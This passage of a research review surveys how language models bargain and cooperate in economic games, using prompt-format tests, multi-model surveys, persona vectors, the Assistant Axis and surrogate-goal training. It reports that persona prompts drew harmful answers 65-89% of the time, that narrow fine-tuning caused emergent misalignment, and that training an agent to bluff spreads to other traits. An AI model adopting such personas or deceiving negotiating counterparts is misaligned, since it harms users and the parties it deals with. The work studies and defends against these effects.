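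Adding numerical payoffs to the stories made the models more self-interested. In the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken (where two players head for a collision and each can swerve or drive straight), equilibrium choices rose by 7.7 percentage points on average, and choices that maximized total payoff fell by 10.6. Choices of the second kind fell by 15 to 30 points for the GPT-5 family, Gemini 3 Flash and two small open models, but hardly changed for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, and rose for Grok 4.1 Fast.

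Removing the story had a much larger effect. Claude 4.5 Opus reached mutual cooperation in 98% of the prisoner's dilemmas when it read the stories, but in none when it saw only a table of payoffs with moves called Action A and Action B. This resembles GPT-4's switch between the business and friends stories, and it is ambiguous for the same reason. A single character who cared about other people might cooperate in a story about an arms race, which can kill people outside the game, and defect in the table, where choosing Action B harms nobody outside it.

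Adding numbers while keeping the story is therefore the better test, because the story still includes the people at risk. But either account can still explain the result. The numbers may lead the model to simulate a different speaker, or the same Assistant may take them as a hint about what the user wants it to maximize.

Cobben and colleagues' data on Chicken count against the idea that a bare payoff table brings out a ruthless character. Such a character should drive straight more often, but Claude 4.5 Opus, which stopped cooperating altogether in the bare prisoner's dilemma, reached the best total payoff in about 94% of bare Chicken games, slightly more than with the stories. In Chicken, unlike the prisoner's dilemma, the better reply depends on what the other player does, and the model seems to have worked out each game separately.

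In Chicken, crashes rose from 6% to 26% across the six models tested when the prompt said that the other side intended to swerve. Both sides often tried to take advantage of this friendly message, which might have been expected to bring out a friendlier character.

### Telling other causes from a change of character

Sampling noise is the easiest alternative to rule out. Cobben and colleagues ran 278 scenarios five times each on 13 models, and 92% of the results matched the most common result for that scenario. A model's overall score varied by only 1.6 points between runs, far less than the effect of adding numbers. In a long game, noise can still produce an unusual first move that later moves build on. An experimenter can check by stopping a game partway and regenerating the next move many times. If the regenerated moves vary widely, randomness is still affecting the play. If they agree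 within each game but differ between games, the earlier moves have shaped what follows, through either a character or a simpler habit.

Format sensitivity is the best candidate explanation for GPT-5.2's collapse with bullet points. To distinguish it from a change of character, researchers could write a generous persona and a ruthless one and present each in all three formats. If bullet points lower cooperation for both, the layout itself pushes the model toward defection. If they make the generous persona kinder and the ruthless one harsher, the layout makes the model follow its persona more closely, which is consistent with either account. Researchers should also count the answers their software couldn't read. Ye and colleagues treated an unreadable answer as a defection after one retry, so a format that led to garbled answers would have appeared to increase defection.

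Responding to format can also be reasonable. In Cobben and colleagues' coordination games, where the players only need to choose the same option, shuffling the order of the options lowered success by 10.5 points on average. In one case, Claude 4.5 Sonnet reasoned that both sides should pick Alpha because it came first in the alphabet and in the text, and a person might well do the same.

A language model may keep alternating because it is continuing the A, B, A, B pattern in its record, whatever character it is playing. Researchers could test this by randomly swapping the meanings of the letters each round, so that the better move in Harmony is sometimes A and sometimes B. A model playing a character who wants points would follow the payoffs, while a model repeating the pattern would keep alternating letters regardless of them. Researchers could also give the model a made-up record of steady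 play and see whether it starts to alternate anyway. If it does, it is probably avoiding its last answer, since the record would contain no alternating pattern to continue.

Weak reasoning plausibly explains the behavior of some small models, but less plausibly that of the large ones. Cobben and colleagues asked models to identify the type of game and find its equilibria. GPT-5.2 scored 96% on the first task and 87% on the second, while Llama 3.2 3B scored 11% and 16%. Qwen's alternation in Harmony doesn't look like simple ignorance of the payoffs, because it chose the better move 94% of the time when it could exchange messages.

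Bad reasoning can even look like perfect rationality. Given only payoff tables, Llama 3.2 3B reached the equilibrium in every prisoner's dilemma, as did Claude 4.5 Opus. But Llama also failed all 28 games in which both players' interests favored the same move, after getting all of them right with the stories. It most likely gave the same letter every time. Games like these and Harmony are good controls for experiments on character, because a generous player and a ruthless one would make the same choice if both wanted points.

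## Surveys of how different models bargain when given no character

Surveys give many models the same prompt, usually without assigning a character, and compare their behavior, whereas the format experiments kept the model fixed and changed the prompt. If post-training gives the Assistant a bargaining style, models should differ in ways that persist across games and opponents.

### The 25-model survey

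In Affonso's survey, 25 models from seven developers played 38 games in 51,906 trials. The prompt contained the rules, the history of play and a request for a move. Affonso labelled the moves with random letters and shuffled their order, so a habit of picking the first option wouldn't look like cooperation. Sixteen mostly small models played each other, themselves and scripted opponents, five times per combination. Nine larger models played only scripted opponents, once per combination.

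Affonso pooled ten cooperation games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic's four frontier models all fell between 69.0% and 71.5%. The table also shows how often each model cooperated right after its opponent had cooperated or defected, and how often it cooperated in the last two of ten rounds.

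| Model | Overall | After cooperation | After defection | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.0% | 88.7% | 8.8% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% | 54.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7% | 72.2% | 1.5% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

Opus 4.6 played almost like tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying the opponent's last move, so its overall cooperation rate depended mostly on its opponents. After the first round, Opus was responding to a cooperative move 72% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model that also had to play GPT-5 Nano and other models. Opus cooperated in 68% of those later rounds and Haiku in about 37%. Haiku would have cooperated in about 51% if it had seen as much cooperation as Opus did and responded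 to each move as it usually did. The opponents' moves therefore account for almost half of the gap, although Haiku may have provoked some of the defections itself.

Affonso describes three endgame patterns. Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 still cooperated in 56% to 59% of final rounds, compared with 10% to 20% for people. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in most rounds until the ninth and then always defected. GPT-5 Nano defected in almost every round. Models from the same developer didn't always follow the same pattern. GPT-4.1's cooperation collapsed at the end, much as Gemini's did, and Sonnet 4.5's cooperation rate fell by almost half.

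Affonso suggests that some Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, but allows that they may simply not reason backward from the last round. Opus 4.6's cooperation rate hardly changed between rounds nine and ten, as one would expect if it kept copying its opponent and ignored the approaching end.

In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, De Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had three newer models, Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, play 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against scripted opponents. The models' final moves ranged from continued cooperation to systematic defection.

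The same researchers, de Melo and colleagues, had first tested Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, with 702 runs per model, and compared them with people. Each opponent had a good, bad or unknown reputation and played either a generous strategy or an extortionate one, which exploited cooperation while cooperating just often enough to keep it coming. The researchers report partial eta squared for each factor, which is the variance due to that factor divided by the sum of that variance and the unexplained variance. It was 0.555 for the opponent's strategy, 0.184 for the opponent's reputation and only 0.046 for the type of player (one of the three models or a person).

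The models still responded differently to the same opponents. When each model was analyzed separately, Claude 3.5 had a value of 0.957 for the opponent's strategy and 0.166 for the opponent's reputation. GPT-4o's values were 0.717 and 0.660, so it weighted an opponent's reputation nearly as heavily as the opponent's actual behavior. These response patterns describe a model's style better than its average cooperation rate does.

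### Whether cooperative models ask for less

In the survey, how cooperative a model was did not predict how much it demanded. Average demands were between 32% and 51% of the total, although this comparison did not include Anthropic's four most cooperative models.

Other results in the survey suggest that cooperativeness isn't a single trait. Affonso looked for common factors behind the models' behavior across games. The strongest explained 24.8% of the variance and the next 10.1%, so most of the variation doesn't follow one general tendency. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in only 19.9% of rounds, yet in games where a player sends money to a partner who may return some of it, its trust score was 0.59, slightly above the average of 0.57 for Anthropic's models.

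The range of demands is also wide enough to change the outcome. Two players who each demand 32 out of 100 leave 36 unclaimed, while two who each demand 51 exceed the total and get nothing.

In the ultimatum game, Anthropic's models offered 40% to 50% of the tokens, and OpenAI's newest models offered less. Claude's offers in this game and its modest claims in the Nash demand game make it look like a mild bargainer that would do badly in a price negotiation.

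### Haggling with a programmed opponent

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, tested this kind of negotiation with a benchmark called TERMS-Bench. Thirteen models each haggled over a single price in the same 1,800 scenarios, for up to ten rounds per scenario. A program decided the opponent's offers, acceptances and walkouts based on a hidden price limit, urgency and attitude. A language model put those decisions into words but couldn't change them. In a third of the scenarios, no price was within both sides' limits.

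Four of the models also appear in Affonso's survey. The last two columns cover only scenarios where a deal was possible.

| Model | Cooperation in Affonso's survey | Deals reached | Share of surplus when it made a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 99.3% | 70% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 50.3% | 52.2% | 36% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.4% | 99.4% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.7% | 99.7% | 64% |

The most cooperative model in Affonso's survey got the best price negotiation results of all 13 models, if failed deals count as zero. GPT-4o Mini, which cooperated more than Gemini 3.1 Pro, was the worst negotiator because it kept walking away from deals it could have made.

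Opus 4.6's behavior in both games could come from a single Assistant that understood the rules. Modest claims are prudent in the Nash demand game, whereas a haggling seller can open high and come down later. In one example, Opus would sell for no less than 49.6, and the buyer would pay up to 82.6. Opus opened at 88, called that a fair starting point, and came down in small steps to 79, which gave it 89% of the surplus. Whether or not a single Assistant explains both results, a researcher can't infer how hard a model haggles from its demands in a one-shot game.

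Zhang and colleagues sort the models into five styles. Some models open high and concede little, others open high but concede quickly, and a third group is balanced. GPT-5.4 tends to accept the other side's offer, and GPT-4o Mini tends to refuse it. In one example that doesn't fit its label, GPT-5.4 is selling with a minimum of 17.8 and accepts 29.72, almost exactly the most the buyer would pay. Zhang and colleagues score this as a gain of about zero, but the seller got almost all of the surplus.

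The differences between styles can also be small. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma 4 31B both took 64% of the surplus in their deals. The opponent accepted Gemini's offer, rather than Gemini accepting the opponent's, in 75.8% of its deals, and the figure for Gemma was 74.1%. Because the cutoff for holding firm is 75%, Zhang and colleagues put Gemini in that group and Gemma among the balanced models. They report that no model changed category across six types of opponent, but Gemini's rate had a standard deviation of 4 points across those types, so it must have fallen below the cutoff for at least one.

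They also report that a model's share of the surplus varied less than half as much across opponents as it did between models. This result depends heavily on GPT-4o Mini, since differences between models account for roughly 80% of the combined variance in the shares with all 13 models but about 60% without it. But most models did worst against the opponent designed to be aggressive, so part of the variation across opponents is common to the models, and their ranking may be more stable than these percentages suggest.

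The ranking held up well when Zhang and colleagues replaced their artificial prices with price histories for 831 Amazon products. For the 11 models they retested, the rank correlation between the two versions was 0.90. They also turned off the opponent's messages for three models, leaving only its offers. The order of the three stayed the same, but Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20 each took about 4 points more of the surplus per deal. The messages seem to have made both models concede slightly more.

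The assigned role mattered more. Twelve of the 13 models took a larger share of the surplus as sellers than as buyers. The difference was 13.6 points for Claude Opus 4.7. A measure of bargaining style should therefore include both roles.

### New versions of the same model

Cooperation fell among OpenAI's small models, but Affonso found that it rose among Google's, from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. The next table compares each model only with others in the same product tier.

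| Product tier | Cooperation, from older to newer versions |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 70.4% (4.5), 71.5% (4.6) |
| Claude Sonnet | 69.0% (4.5), 70.9% (4.6) |
| GPT, full size | 53.7% (4.1), 23.0% (5.3), 48.4% (5.4) |
| GPT Mini | 50.3% (4o), 38.5% (4.1), 6.3% (5) |
| GPT Nano | 15.1% (4.1), 1.5% (5) |
| Gemini Flash | 8.3% (2.0), 28.5% (2.5), 56.8% (3) |
| Gemini Pro | 56.2% (3), 35.7% (3.1) |

OpenAI's Mini and Nano models did become less cooperative, but cooperation among its full-size models fell and then recovered. Google's Flash models became more cooperative, while its Pro model became less so. The rates for the full-size and Pro models each come from 56 to 90 trials, with margins of error of 6 to 10 points, so the larger changes are too big to be chance. Anthropic's frontier models were the only ones that hardly changed, but that comparison covers a single update.

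Affonso suggests that larger models cooperate more because they have more capacity to represent cooperative norms. GPT-5.4's 48.4% is much higher than GPT-5 Mini's 6.3%, but the two models differed in version and opponents as well as size. A fair test of size would have models from the same generation play the same opponents.

Price negotiation also changed between model versions. In TERMS-Bench, OpenAI's share of the surplus per deal rose from 54% with GPT-5.4 to 61% with GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's fell from 70% with Opus 4.6 to 67% with Opus 4.7. A company's purchasing agent may therefore bargain differently after a model upgrade, even if the prompt stays the same.

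### When the partner keeps changing

People cooperate less when they can't expect to meet the same partner again. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) uses data from an experiment in which people played 100 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. Participants cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% when partners were shuffled. Gao and Raffo had five small open-weight models play similar games and told them whether their partner would change.

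Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in every round of both versions. Gemma 7B's cooperation rate fell from 93% to 88%, and Falcon 7B's stayed above 87%. Llama 3.1 8B and Phi Mini cooperated more with shuffled partners, and Phi Mini's rate rose from 28% to 50%. Gao and Raffo conclude that several models tend strongly to cooperate by default.

Behaving the same way when partners are shuffled is not good evidence of a stable character. Shuffling removes a player's incentive to cooperate now in order to earn a partner's cooperation later. A model that keeps cooperating could have a generous disposition, or it could be ignoring what the prompt says about its partner.

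The letters are a likely explanation in this case. The cooperative move was always B, for blue, and always came first in the prompt. The same model, Qwen 2.5 7B, alternated between A and B almost every round in the study by Lorè, Zhu and Heydari. Its two "defaults" are opposites, which suggests that both come from how the model handles the prompt.

The prompt also told each model that it was a human with limited ability to compute optimal strategies, which gave it a character of sorts. Gao and Raffo ran only one 100-round game per model and condition.

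Other recent surveys confirm that a model family can look very different from one setup to the next. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) had groups of identical agents decide how much of 20 tokens to contribute to the group. Claude cooperated 100% of the time, GPT-4o 99.7%, Gemini 96%, DeepSeek 64%, Grok 16% and Qwen 0%. Gemini gave the most, an average of 12 tokens compared with Claude's 10, even though it cooperated less often. GPT-4o was nearly as cooperative as Claude here, but it was the least cooperative of the three models in de Melo and colleagues' first study.

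*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) compared strategies from four models told to be aggressive, cooperative or neutral. Neutral strategies playing each other cooperated at least 99.9% of the time for Claude 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 88% for GPT-5.4 Mini. In Affonso's survey, the same two Gemini models cooperated only 28.5% and 35.7% of the time. The models differed more when told to be aggressive. Aggressive Gemini 3.1 Pro strategies playing each other still cooperated 41% of the time, compared with less than 1% for Claude 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Mini.

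### What differences between developers can show

Models from different developers play differently, as the dominant-persona account predicts. But none of these surveys varied a model's training, so the differences could come from character training, reinforcement learning on mathematics and games, pretraining data or model size. The simulator account is also consistent with them, because each developer's training may weight the same set of characters differently.

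Affonso calls the developer the main predictor of cooperation, but the supporting table gives only averages and ranges. The published rates imply that differences between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for about 36% of the variance among their 20 models, and differences between models from the same company account for the other 64%. Not all Anthropic models were highly cooperative. Among the 16 models that all played each other, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated less than Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-4o Mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash.

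Affonso also compared word frequencies in the models' written reasoning and found that Anthropic's models resembled each other closely while OpenAI's did not. Claude models wrote about fairness more often than the others did. Such vocabulary may help identify a model's developer without indicating how hard the model bargains.

The surveys provide even less evidence of stability across wordings. Affonso planned to vary cover stories, goals and personality prompts but did not do so at scale. GPT-5.2's reaction to bullet points shows how much a survey can miss by testing only one format. TERMS-Bench used one basic prompt for its ranking, set the temperature to zero and ran each scenario once per model, so it can't show how much a model's bargaining varies when the same negotiation is repeated.

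Zhang and colleagues tested a different prompt on one model, GPT-5. They used an automatic optimizer to expand three short tips into detailed advice about openings, concessions and walking away. GPT-5's average score rose from 0.674 to 0.776, where a score of 1 means taking the whole surplus or correctly leaving an impossible deal. That gain is comparable to the difference between GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 in the main ranking. The result shows that instructions can improve a model's bargaining substantially, but it doesn't measure sensitivity to neutral rewording, because the new prompt added bargaining advice.

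### How to measure a bargaining style

To compare models properly, researchers would have each one play several games in several neutral wordings, with repeated runs of each combination. They could then express every result as a share of the surplus and estimate how much of the variance comes from each source. Wordings or games that make one model tougher and another softer would distort the comparison. A wording that makes every model 5 points tougher would matter little, because the differences between models would stay about the same.

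Let V(model) be the variance between models' overall averages, V(game) and V(wording) the variance in how differently the models react to particular games and wordings, and V(run) the variance between repeated runs. With g games, w wordings and r runs of each combination, the share of the variance in the measured averages that reflects lasting differences between models is approximately:

V(model) / [V(model) + V(game)/g + V(wording)/w + V(run)/(g × w × r)]

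Suppose the four standard deviations are 8, 8, 6 and 10 points respectively. With a single run of one game in one wording, 64/264, or 24%, of the variation reflects lasting differences. Repeating that prompt 100 times raises the figure to 39%. Spreading the 100 runs over four games and five wordings, with five runs of each combination, raises it to 73%. A very large survey can therefore measure style poorly if it always uses the same prompt.

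Researchers should publish all four variances. V(wording) is the most relevant to the dispute between the two accounts, provided that some wordings hint at a speaker without asking the model to play another character. A large V(game) would be a reason to describe each model with a profile, such as "modest in one-shot demands, tough in haggling", instead of a single score.

Surveys should also publish each model's distribution of demands, since an average can hide two different characters. Every model should face the same scripted opponents in both roles. Otherwise, a model that mostly copies its opponents will seem generous or ruthless depending on which ones it faces.

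## Experiments that change or read the model's internals

Researchers can rarely tell from a model's offers alone whether it has switched characters or is following instructions as the Assistant, but they can look for the difference in its activations. They can also try to change the model's character by altering its activations or its weights (the parameters that training adjusts).

### Persona vectors

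Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 to find character traits inside a network. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that their method needs only a plain-language description of the trait. Researchers record the model's activations as it produces some responses that show the trait and some that don't. The persona vector is the average activation with the trait minus the average without it. If a layer had only two numbers and the averages were (3, 5) and (2, 1), the vector would be (1, 4). Adding a multiple of the vector to the activations while the model writes strengthens the trait, and subtracting one weakens it. Researchers can also monitor the trait by measuring how far new activations point along the vector.

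According to Marks and colleagues, Chen and colleagues found vectors for traits such as evil, sycophancy and making things up. System prompts, examples in the context and fine-tuning all moved models along the same vectors. This supports the idea that prompts and training draw on the same set of characters.

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, took the method into economic games. They had Qwen 2.5 7B respond to 50 moral dilemmas about matters such as charity and helping coworkers, with instructions to be altruistic or not. From the responses they computed an altruism vector x at layer 20 of the network's 28 layers. During the games they replaced the activation a at that layer with:

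a + βx

Without steering (β = 0), the model gave away an average of $15 out of $100 in the dictator game. At β = 3, it gave as much as $55. Steering also raised its offers in the ultimatum game. A vector computed from moral dilemmas changed how the model divided money, as one would expect if generosity were part of a general character.

Steering away from altruism worked much less well. The model became slightly more selfish down to β = −2, but at more negative values its offers in both games went up again. A developer therefore can't count on getting a tough negotiator by steering a mild one away from altruism.

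The model's choices also did not match its words. In a game where the model could compensate a player it had harmed, raising β from 0 to 5 tripled the altruism ratings GPT-4.1 mini gave it but increased the payment by only half. With a forgiveness vector, stronger steering made the model sound more forgiving but entrust less money to someone who had betrayed it before. It described sums of around $30 as a careful step toward rebuilding trust.

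Sun and Zhang built their vectors by telling the model how to behave, so the altruism vector may represent either an altruistic character or the Assistant following an instruction to be altruistic. Adding the vector would increase giving in either case, and the increase would not distinguish a change of character from obedience.

### A cooperative direction that depends on two words

An internal direction can control a model's play without representing a character. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, found a direction in Llama 3 8B that controlled cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. They set the activation's component along this direction to 20 different values at a single layer. The probability of cooperating rose steadily from 0% at the lowest value to 92.5% at the highest, and the model still wrote fluent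 text. Adding random directions had erratic effects.

Steering the model in the "cooperative" direction made it more likely to hunt hare in the stag hunt, a game where both players do best by hunting the stag together and hare is the safe choice that needs no partner. If the direction controlled how cooperative a character the model was playing, steering should have made the model more cooperative in this game too.

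Lekeas and Stamatopoulos then tested four models on prisoner's dilemmas that differed only in the names of the moves.

| Model | Cooperation with "Cooperate" and "Defect" | Cooperation with "Circle" and "Square" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 100% | 72% |
| Llama 3 70B | 100% | 52% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 100% | 36% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 89% | 47% |

Inside Llama 3 8B, the preference for cooperating normally rises sharply in the late layers before the final layer reduces it. This rise disappeared when the options had neutral names. The base model already showed the rise, so post-training didn't create it. The simplest explanation is that the network has learned what usually follows the word "cooperate", which has more to do with vocabulary than with who is speaking. A survey that uses these labels may measure the same word association.

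Some of the evidence is weak. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos recomputed the direction from new examples, the new direction was almost perpendicular to the original, and setting its value barely affected the choice. They also claim that internal readings from three models match how those models play after reasoning step by step. But in their results, Llama 3 70B had the highest internal reading for cooperation and still defected almost every time after reasoning this way.

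### The Assistant Axis

A persona vector captures one trait. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked instead for the main differences between whole characters. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, including consultants, pirates and ghosts. For each role, each model answered 240 questions under each of five prompts, giving 1,200 responses. The researchers averaged the activations for each role, leaving out responses in which the model didn't take on the role, and used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the averages varied most.

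The first of these directions was nearly the same in all three models, with fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts at one end and evaluators and consultants at the other. The Assistant, recorded when the models had no role to play, lay within 3% of the professional end of the range. Lu and colleagues then defined the Assistant Axis more directly, as the Assistant's average activation minus the average for the roles the models had fully adopted.

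To test whether post-training had created the axis, the researchers steered the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B along it while the models completed openings such as "My job is to". When steered toward the Assistant end, the models described therapists and consultants more often and people with a religious purpose less often. The Assistant seems to have developed from helpful human characters that the base models could already play, as both accounts would predict.

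The axis may also help to distinguish obedience from a change of character. When Lu and colleagues told Qwen to be an economist and asked where it came from, it answered as an Assistant doing an economist's job, saying that Alibaba had developed it. After they steered it away from the Assistant, it answered as a character who was an economist, claiming to have been born in São Paulo. A model told to negotiate ruthlessly could likewise stay near the Assistant end of the axis or move away from it, and its position might help show whether its character had changed, even if its demands were the same in both cases.

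#### What moves a model along the axis

Lu and colleagues had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations for each of four subjects. The models being tested stayed close to the Assistant end when they helped with coding or writing, but drifted away when a user was working through emotional problems or the conversation turned to the nature and self-awareness of AI. Haggling wasn't one of the subjects. It could be similar enough to a bounded practical task to keep models near the Assistant end, but a seller who pleads hardship might cause drift as a distressed user did.

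The content of a user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mainly on that message and not on its earlier position. In a negotiation, that would mean an agent pulled out of character by an insult could return to it as soon as the other side went back to discussing the price. The simulator account instead predicts that early moves commit a run to one character. However, messages in the same conversation share a subject, so the latest message may predict the model's position mostly because it reflects the subject of the whole conversation.

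#### Limiting the drift

Lu and colleagues also found a way to keep a model near the Assistant, which they call activation capping. If h is the activation at a layer, v is the direction of the axis and τ is the lowest allowed position, they replace h with:

h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

The term ⟨h, v⟩ is the model's current position on the axis. If v has length 1, τ is 5 and the position is 2, the formula moves the activation 3 units toward the Assistant. If the position is above 5, the formula leaves the activation unchanged.

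They tested this with prompts that assign the model a persona willing to help with something harmful. Without capping, these prompts got harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, while the same questions without a persona got them at most 4.5% of the time. Capping 8 of Qwen's 64 layers, or 16 of Llama's 80, reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without impairing performance on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

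Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training only "loosely tethers" models to the Assistant. This weakens the strongest version of the dominant-persona account, although the three open models may be easier to dislodge than the best current ones. The axis measures only how far a model has moved from the Assistant, not which character it has moved toward. Angels and demons were about equally far from the Assistant, but models playing demons gave more harmful answers. A ruthless dealer and an overgenerous friend could be equally far away too, so the axis might show that an agent had left its usual character but not whether its price would rise or fall.

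### A coin flip in the user's turn

The drift experiments show other characters displacing the Assistant. Marks and colleagues found, conversely, that the Assistant's preferences affected text that another speaker was supposed to be writing.

In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue an unfinished message from a user. The user offers two tasks and says that a coin flip will decide between them. Heads means calculating the chance of rolling a 7 with two dice, which is one of Claude's favorite tasks. Tails means helping to poison a city's water supply, which is one of its least favorite. The message stops just before the result. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time.

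The researchers repeated the test in 50 versions, pairing each of five preferred tasks with each of five disliked ones and swapping which task went with heads. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still tended to favor the outcome that led to the preferred task. Its base model usually gave each outcome about a 50% probability.

This is surprising because post-training teaches a model to write the Assistant's lines, and here it was writing the user's. A user reporting a fair coin flip has no reason to say "heads" more often when heads means a pleasant task for Claude. If the preferences belonged only to a character that the model plays in the Assistant's turn, they should have had no effect here. A neutral simulator would have stayed near 50%, as the base model did.

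Marks and colleagues offer three explanations. The language model itself may have acquired the Assistant's preferences, as the shoggoth view allows. It may have learned to write stories in which events turn out as the Assistant would prefer. Or the Assistant's traits may carry over to every character the model plays, in which case it could still be true that only characters have preferences.

A narrower explanation of the water supply example is that the model may avoid text that leads toward dangerous content. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also changes the subject when it has to continue a list of instructions for making anthrax, even outside a conversation. A bargaining version of the test could use harmless outcomes, such as a coin flip between a good and a bad price for the Assistant's client. If the model were biased toward the good price, an agent that imagines the other side's reply before making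 an offer might write that reply too favorably and overestimate the chance that its offer will be accepted.

### Training that changes more than its target

Changes to the weights persist across conversations without any special prompt or steering. They can also affect behavior beyond what was trained, as in the insecure-code example described earlier, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Marks and colleagues describe follow-up work on GPT-4o that traced much of this effect to one internal "toxic persona" feature. The feature was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text, and researchers could strengthen or weaken the misalignment by steering with it. The narrow training had apparently brought out a set of traits that the model already associated with each other.

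The effect is widespread, but it varies with the model and the training data. All four models in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) became misaligned after narrow fine-tuning, including one whose pretraining data contained extra examples of well-behaved AI. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured eight kinds of bad behavior in eight models after training on 13 datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data. When they controlled for response length, they also found that the rapid recovery others had reported after a little corrective training largely disappeared. So a company that trains a sales agent to bluff should expect the training to affect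 other traits, but it would have to test which ones.

Training on bargaining changes how a model bargains. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a trained Qwen model with 30 billion parameters played the buyer and scored 0.84 on a measure of the share of surplus it captured, while GPT-5.4, without this training, scored 0.44. The effect also depends on the kind of training. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, imitating example negotiations made two smaller models selective about the deals they accepted, and reinforcement learning then pushed them toward closing deals. Training can evidently store a bargaining style in a model's weights, whether or not that style is related to character.

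### Surrogate goals

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) describes the most detailed attempt to give a language model one specific bargaining disposition. An agent with a surrogate goal treats threats against something its principal doesn't value as if they were real threats.

In one of their scenarios, a fraudulent company called ScamCo tells David, who owns a restaurant, to buy a listing in its directory. If he refuses, ScamCo will pay to spread damaging rumors about him. Suppose David's agent cares as much about stopping ScamCo from burning the same amount of its own money as it does about stopping the rumors. ScamCo can then threaten to burn the money instead, and the agent will give in just as often. If the agent refuses and ScamCo carries out this threat, David loses nothing. The arrangement works only if ScamCo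 believes that the agent will respond this way. An agent that cares equally about both outcomes also gives ScamCo no reason to prefer the harmless threat, so David might want it to give in slightly less often to the harmful one.

#### The scenarios and the methods

Oesterheld and colleagues used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, then filtered and corrected them by hand. Each has an ordinary threat, a surrogate threat to burn money at the same cost to the threatener, and a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas. The agent can give in or refuse. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are now several generations old.

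In early trials, before any training for the experiment, some models never gave in to threats, while even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to ordinary ones. Oesterheld and colleagues had to add instructions that made the responses more varied and discouraged giving in to pointless threats. Their suggested explanation for why models give in to pointless threats fits the simulator account. When someone in a book or article threatens to bake nine very salty loaves of bread, the other person usually has some reason to mind, so a model trained on such text learns to predict that the threat will work.

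The simplest of the four methods is a prompt that explains surrogate goals and gives examples of the different kinds of threat. The second uses scaffolding, which is software that organizes several calls to a model. The first prompt asks the model whether the scenario contains a surrogate threat. If it does, a second prompt asks the model to rewrite that threat as the corresponding ordinary threat, and a third asks for a response to the rewritten scenario. The third method is the same except that it uses a version of GPT-3.5 fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

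The separate prompts keep the model from seeing the explanation of surrogate goals when it decides. If it saw the explanation, it might reason that nobody will get hurt and refuse to give in, or it might write more like a game theory text. If the first two steps worked perfectly, the model would respond to both kinds of threat in the same way.

The fourth method fine-tunes GPT-3.5 to respond directly. In the simplest version, Oesterheld and colleagues collected the model's own responses to ordinary threats and trained it to give the same responses to the matching surrogate threats. Because these responses never mention burning money, the researchers expected the training to confuse the model, but it worked surprisingly well. They trained on 69 scenarios and tested on the other 32.

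#### Success and side effects

For each scenario, the researchers compared the probability of giving in to the surrogate threat after the change with the probability of giving in to the ordinary threat before it. They averaged the squared differences, so a perfect method would score 0, and a score of 0.001 means a typical difference of about 3 percentage points.

They estimated each probability from 20 responses, so they had to correct for sampling noise. If both true probabilities were 50%, the observed rates would still differ by chance, and the uncorrected score would average 2 × 0.25/20 = 0.025, which corresponds to a difference of about 16 percentage points.

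The next table also shows how much each method changed decisions about burning money when nobody was making a threat. The researchers wrote 1,216 such scenarios to check whether an agent would, for example, waste resources campaigning against artists who burn banknotes.

| Method | Match between surrogate and ordinary threats | Average change when there was no threat |
|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | Much worse than the others | Just over 5 points with step-by-step reasoning, more than 10 without |
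| Three steps, with or without a fine-tuned rewriter | Close second | 1 to 5 points |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9 points |

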